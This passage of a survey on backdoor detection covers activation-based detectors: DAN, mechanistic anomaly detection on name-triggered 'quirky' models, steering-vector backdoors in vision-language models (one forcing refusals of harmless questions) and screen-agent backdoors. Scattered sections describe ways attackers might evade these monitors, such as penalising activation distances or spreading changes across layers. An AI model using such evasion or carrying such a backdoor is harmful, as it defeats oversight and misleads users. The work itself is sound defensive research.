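Detection from the last layer works poorly against most of these attacks and does little better than chance against RIPPLES. By that layer, many triggered reviews have activations close to those of ordinary positive reviews. Early layers miss some triggers because DAN, like Lee and colleagues' detector, measures distance to the nearest class average, and a triggered negative review can still be close to the average for ordinary negative ones.

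Combining the layers works much better than choosing one. Across four of the attacks, DAN missed an average of 0.8% of triggered reviews with its threshold set for 5% false positives. It missed 23.2% using only layer 6 and 69.6% using only layer 12. Layer 12 caught no reviews with embedding poisoning, despite its AUROC of 0.786. Averaging the normalised distances instead of taking the maximum raised the share missed to 8.3%. Normalisation halved the misses with the maximum but made results with the average worse.

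The next table gives the share of triggered texts that DAN and two other detectors caught, averaged over six attacks. RAP adds a specially chosen word to the text and measures how much the output probability changes. The thresholds were meant to allow 5% false positives, and the actual rates averaged between 4.7% and 6.2%.

| Dataset | DAN | RAP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 99.5% | 90.7% | 22.6% |
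| IMDB, full film reviews | 96.9% | 86.4% | 72.8% |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | 90.5% | 81.4% | 63.5% |

DAN also needs only the pass through the model that produces the prediction, while STRIP needed 20 passes per text in this setup.

DAN did worst against embedding poisoning on Twitter, where it missed 30.1% of triggered posts. This is consistent with Mo and colleagues' Twitter tests, which used the same kind of trigger and in which DAN raised many false alarms.

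DAN's results also vary with the language model. It missed an average of 1.1% of triggered reviews on RoBERTa and 9.8% on DeBERTa, two later models similar to BERT. On DeBERTa, it missed 44.9% of reviews when the trigger was a sentence. Further training on clean data did not help the attacker evade DAN. When Chen and colleagues backdoored a BERT model on one set of reviews and then trained it on clean SST-2 sentences, DAN missed at most 0.05% of triggered sentences.

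They also added a penalty during training that pulled triggered activations towards clean ones. DAN then missed 1.5% of reviews with a rare-word trigger, 10.2% of those with a trigger sentence and none of those with embedding poisoning. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but triggered activations stayed far from clean ones in some layers, and DAN uses the maximum distance across layers. An attacker who penalised that maximum directly might evade detection more often.

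### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A text generator chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. The defender can compare a prompt with all clean prompts, or with clean prompts for the same task, but not with clean examples of a predicted class. In an image classifier, comparing an input with clean examples of its predicted class exposes a triggered stop sign that the model labels as a speed-limit sign.

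Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look ordinary. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction looks the same in both cases, so a detector has to find a difference in how the model arrives at it.

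A backdoor is one such difference. The model normally predicts "speed limit" because of the digits on a sign, but on a triggered input it does so because of a yellow square. Mechanistic anomaly detection covers more than backdoors because it doesn't assume that an attacker or a trigger caused the unusual process.

### Language models with two ways of answering

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (EleutherAI, 2025) trained two open-weight language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions in two ways. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gives the right answer when it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others. The Bob-like names therefore act as triggers.

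The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each type. A detector had to score Bob prompts higher than Alice prompts, although both kinds of prompt differed from its reference data in difficulty and names. This is harder than tests whose clean inputs come from the same source as the reference images.

Some detectors scored the activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which quickly approximates how much altering a particular model component would change the final answer. These features are closer to the idea of a mechanism because they measure which parts of the network influence the answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

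| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test inputs | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how densely clean examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The method in the last row adapts SPECTRE by using trusted clean inputs to compute the covariance for whitening. It needs many test inputs at once, so it can't detect the first abnormal prompt as it arrives.

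The other averages are too low for reliable detection. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch about 35% of Bob prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.741 would catch about 23%. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may serve as weak detectors but need improvement before they are relied on in high-stakes settings.

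The attribution features gave no consistent advantage, as EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported for earlier versions of the project. In the later experiments, attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, so the two kinds of feature contain partly different information. But simply joining them did not improve detection.

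Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average over detectors and the best result of any detector. The best result is optimistic because a defender can't choose the detector after seeing the results.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
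| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the sentiment task, yet the average detector did no better than guessing. Llama's poor result on populations is also a real detection failure. Its low scores on some other tasks don't count as detection failures, because it never learned the faulty rule on those tasks well enough to behave differently on the test questions.

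Some of the difficulty comes from the reference data. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector could rate an ordinary hard question as just as unusual as one with Bob's name. Mistral's best AUROC on this task was only 0.642. But Mistral's detectors did well on the population questions, which had a similar imbalance, so a shift in the answers doesn't always make detection fail.

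### How far apart the two groups have to be

Johnston and colleagues measured the separation between Alice and Bob prompts in a layer as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the two groups, and tr(Σ) is the total variance, summed over all activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

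A simplified calculation gives nearly the same limits. Both models have 4,096 activations per token in each layer. If these are independent and each has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4,096. With S = 0.01, the averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart, but this adds only 41 to a squared Mahalanobis distance that averages 4,096 on clean prompts and has a standard deviation of about 90. The detector would catch about 12% of Bob prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. With S = 0.1, the difference adds 410, and the detector would catch more than 99%.

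The close match is partly luck, because real activations have unequal variances. But it suggests that the Mahalanobis distance is diluting a large change in one direction, as in the earlier example with 512 activations.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the group averages explained detection performance well, and that Llama separated the groups less than Mistral did. Llama also had a lower average loss on the tasks, meaning it fitted the training answers better, so better performance doesn't guarantee a more visible internal difference. Two models are too few to show whether this is a general trend.

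### Unusual names or unusual processes

A detector can give Bob prompts high scores without detecting the faulty rule, because it might only be responding to an unfamiliar name. The original datasets used just "Alice" and "Bob", and detectors did better on most tasks with those two names than with the larger set, so some of their success probably came from detecting the name.

The larger set makes this harder because the test includes unfamiliar names of both kinds. But the names determine which process the model should use, and the model's activations may represent "this is a Bob-like name" separately from the calculation that follows.

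On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree, so that the faulty rule gives the right answer, and 0.790 on questions where they disagree. It clearly wasn't just detecting wrong answers. A defender looking for unusual processes would count alarms on the first group as correct, but one who cares only about harmful outputs might count them as false, as with TED and triggers that had no effect on the prediction.

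None of these experiments included an adversary. Anyone who can optimise a model's activations against such a monitor may be able to get abnormal behaviour classified as normal.

### Steps between layers in vision-language models

A detector can avoid class averages by comparing an input's activations in one layer with its activations in the next. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, used this approach on models that process both text and images. Their backdoors are built into the architecture. The attacker adds code to the model's files that looks for a trigger in the text and, if it finds one, adds a fixed list of numbers s to the activations h of one layer:

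h′ = h + s · T(x)

T(x) is about 1 if the trigger is present and about 0 otherwise. The method needs no poisoned samples and leaves clean inputs unchanged.

The detector computes the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of consecutive layers. The similarity is 1 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a layer would normally leave the activations (10, 0) unchanged, giving a similarity of 1. If the attacker adds (0, 10), the result is (10, 10) and the similarity falls to 0.71.

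An isolation forest then learns the normal pattern of similarities from clean inputs. It builds many decision trees that split these inputs at random values of random features. An unusual input tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the forest scores inputs that are isolated quickly as more abnormal.

Briglia and colleagues tested the detector on two models:

| | BLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
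| Model's task | Finding images that match a text | Answering questions about images |
| Backdoor's effect | Changes the gender of people in the results | Makes the model refuse harmless questions |
| Clean data for the detector | Search texts about men and women | Ordinary questions about images |
| Features per input | 12 | 108 |
| False positive rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Triggered inputs caught | 92.4% of 1,500 | 100% of 500 |

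For Qwen3-VL, the detector calculates three similarities at each of 36 steps. The first uses the activations of all tokens, the second uses their average, and the third uses only the last token's activations. Varying text length is less of a problem here because consecutive layers have the same number of tokens for a given input.

After an alarm, Briglia and colleagues removed the word that contributed most to the score. This cancelled the alarm for 98.2% of triggered inputs on Qwen3-VL and 87.8% on BLIP. A defender could use the same check to identify the trigger, which could be valuable because the backdoor code is hard to spot. Of 14 machine-learning practitioners who reviewed the relevant files, only one found a backdoor, and only after a warning that the files might contain one.

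Adding a large change at one layer is a favourable case for this detector, as the Trojan attack was for NIC. A model trained on poisoned samples could spread the change over many layers. In the example with two activations, adding (0, 1) in each of ten layers also ends at (10, 10), but the similarity never falls below 0.995. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. The high detection rates therefore don't carry over to vision-language models with learned backdoors.

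### Agents that operate a screen

Kou and colleagues tested learned backdoors in a vision-language model. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B receives a screenshot and an instruction and decides what to click or type. There are too many possible actions to compute an average for each, so the detector compares every step with a single average of clean activations. It reads the last layer's activations at the position that produces the first token of the action, and uses the Mahalanobis distance as a first test.

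Steps that look unusual go through a second test. The detector changes the instruction and blurs parts of the screen, measures how far the activations move each time, and compares the results with those for clean steps that are equally far from the average. A new instruction should move the activations considerably on an ordinary step, but may hardly move them if a trigger controls the action.

These are the shares of triggered steps that Kou and colleagues caught with the distance alone and with both tests, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The shares cover only steps where the agent carried out the attacker's action.

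| Trigger | Distance alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a fixed corner | 99.9% | 100% |
| Pop-up banner | 99.9% | 100% |
| Icon that makes the agent type a text | 100% | 99.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Icon in a random place, which the agent clicks | 53.2% | 96.2% |

The distance alone misses nearly half the steps with a randomly placed icon, although its AUROC for that trigger is 0.989. With this trigger, the attacker's action differs from screen to screen, and the activations stay close to those of ordinary clicks. The second test helps because changing the instruction moves the activations much less on these steps than on clean ones.

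Kou and colleagues adapted two detectors that perturb the input or the model and check for changes in the output. Both did very badly on this task. One of them, IBD-PSC, had beaten TED++ on several image attacks, but here it caught at most 2.6% of triggered steps for any of the five triggers.

Kou and colleagues finalized the score after seeing results on these five attacks, so the results on two held-out models are better evidence. On a different agent with the randomly placed icon, the distance alone caught 30.1% of triggered steps and both tests together caught 88.3%. On a model with a new full-screen pattern, the distance alone caught slightly more, 99.8% compared with 97.5% for both tests together.

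The second test also needs more clean data. With 200 clean steps for calibration instead of about 600, the combined detector caught 71.5% of steps with the original full-screen pattern, while the distance alone still caught 84.5%.
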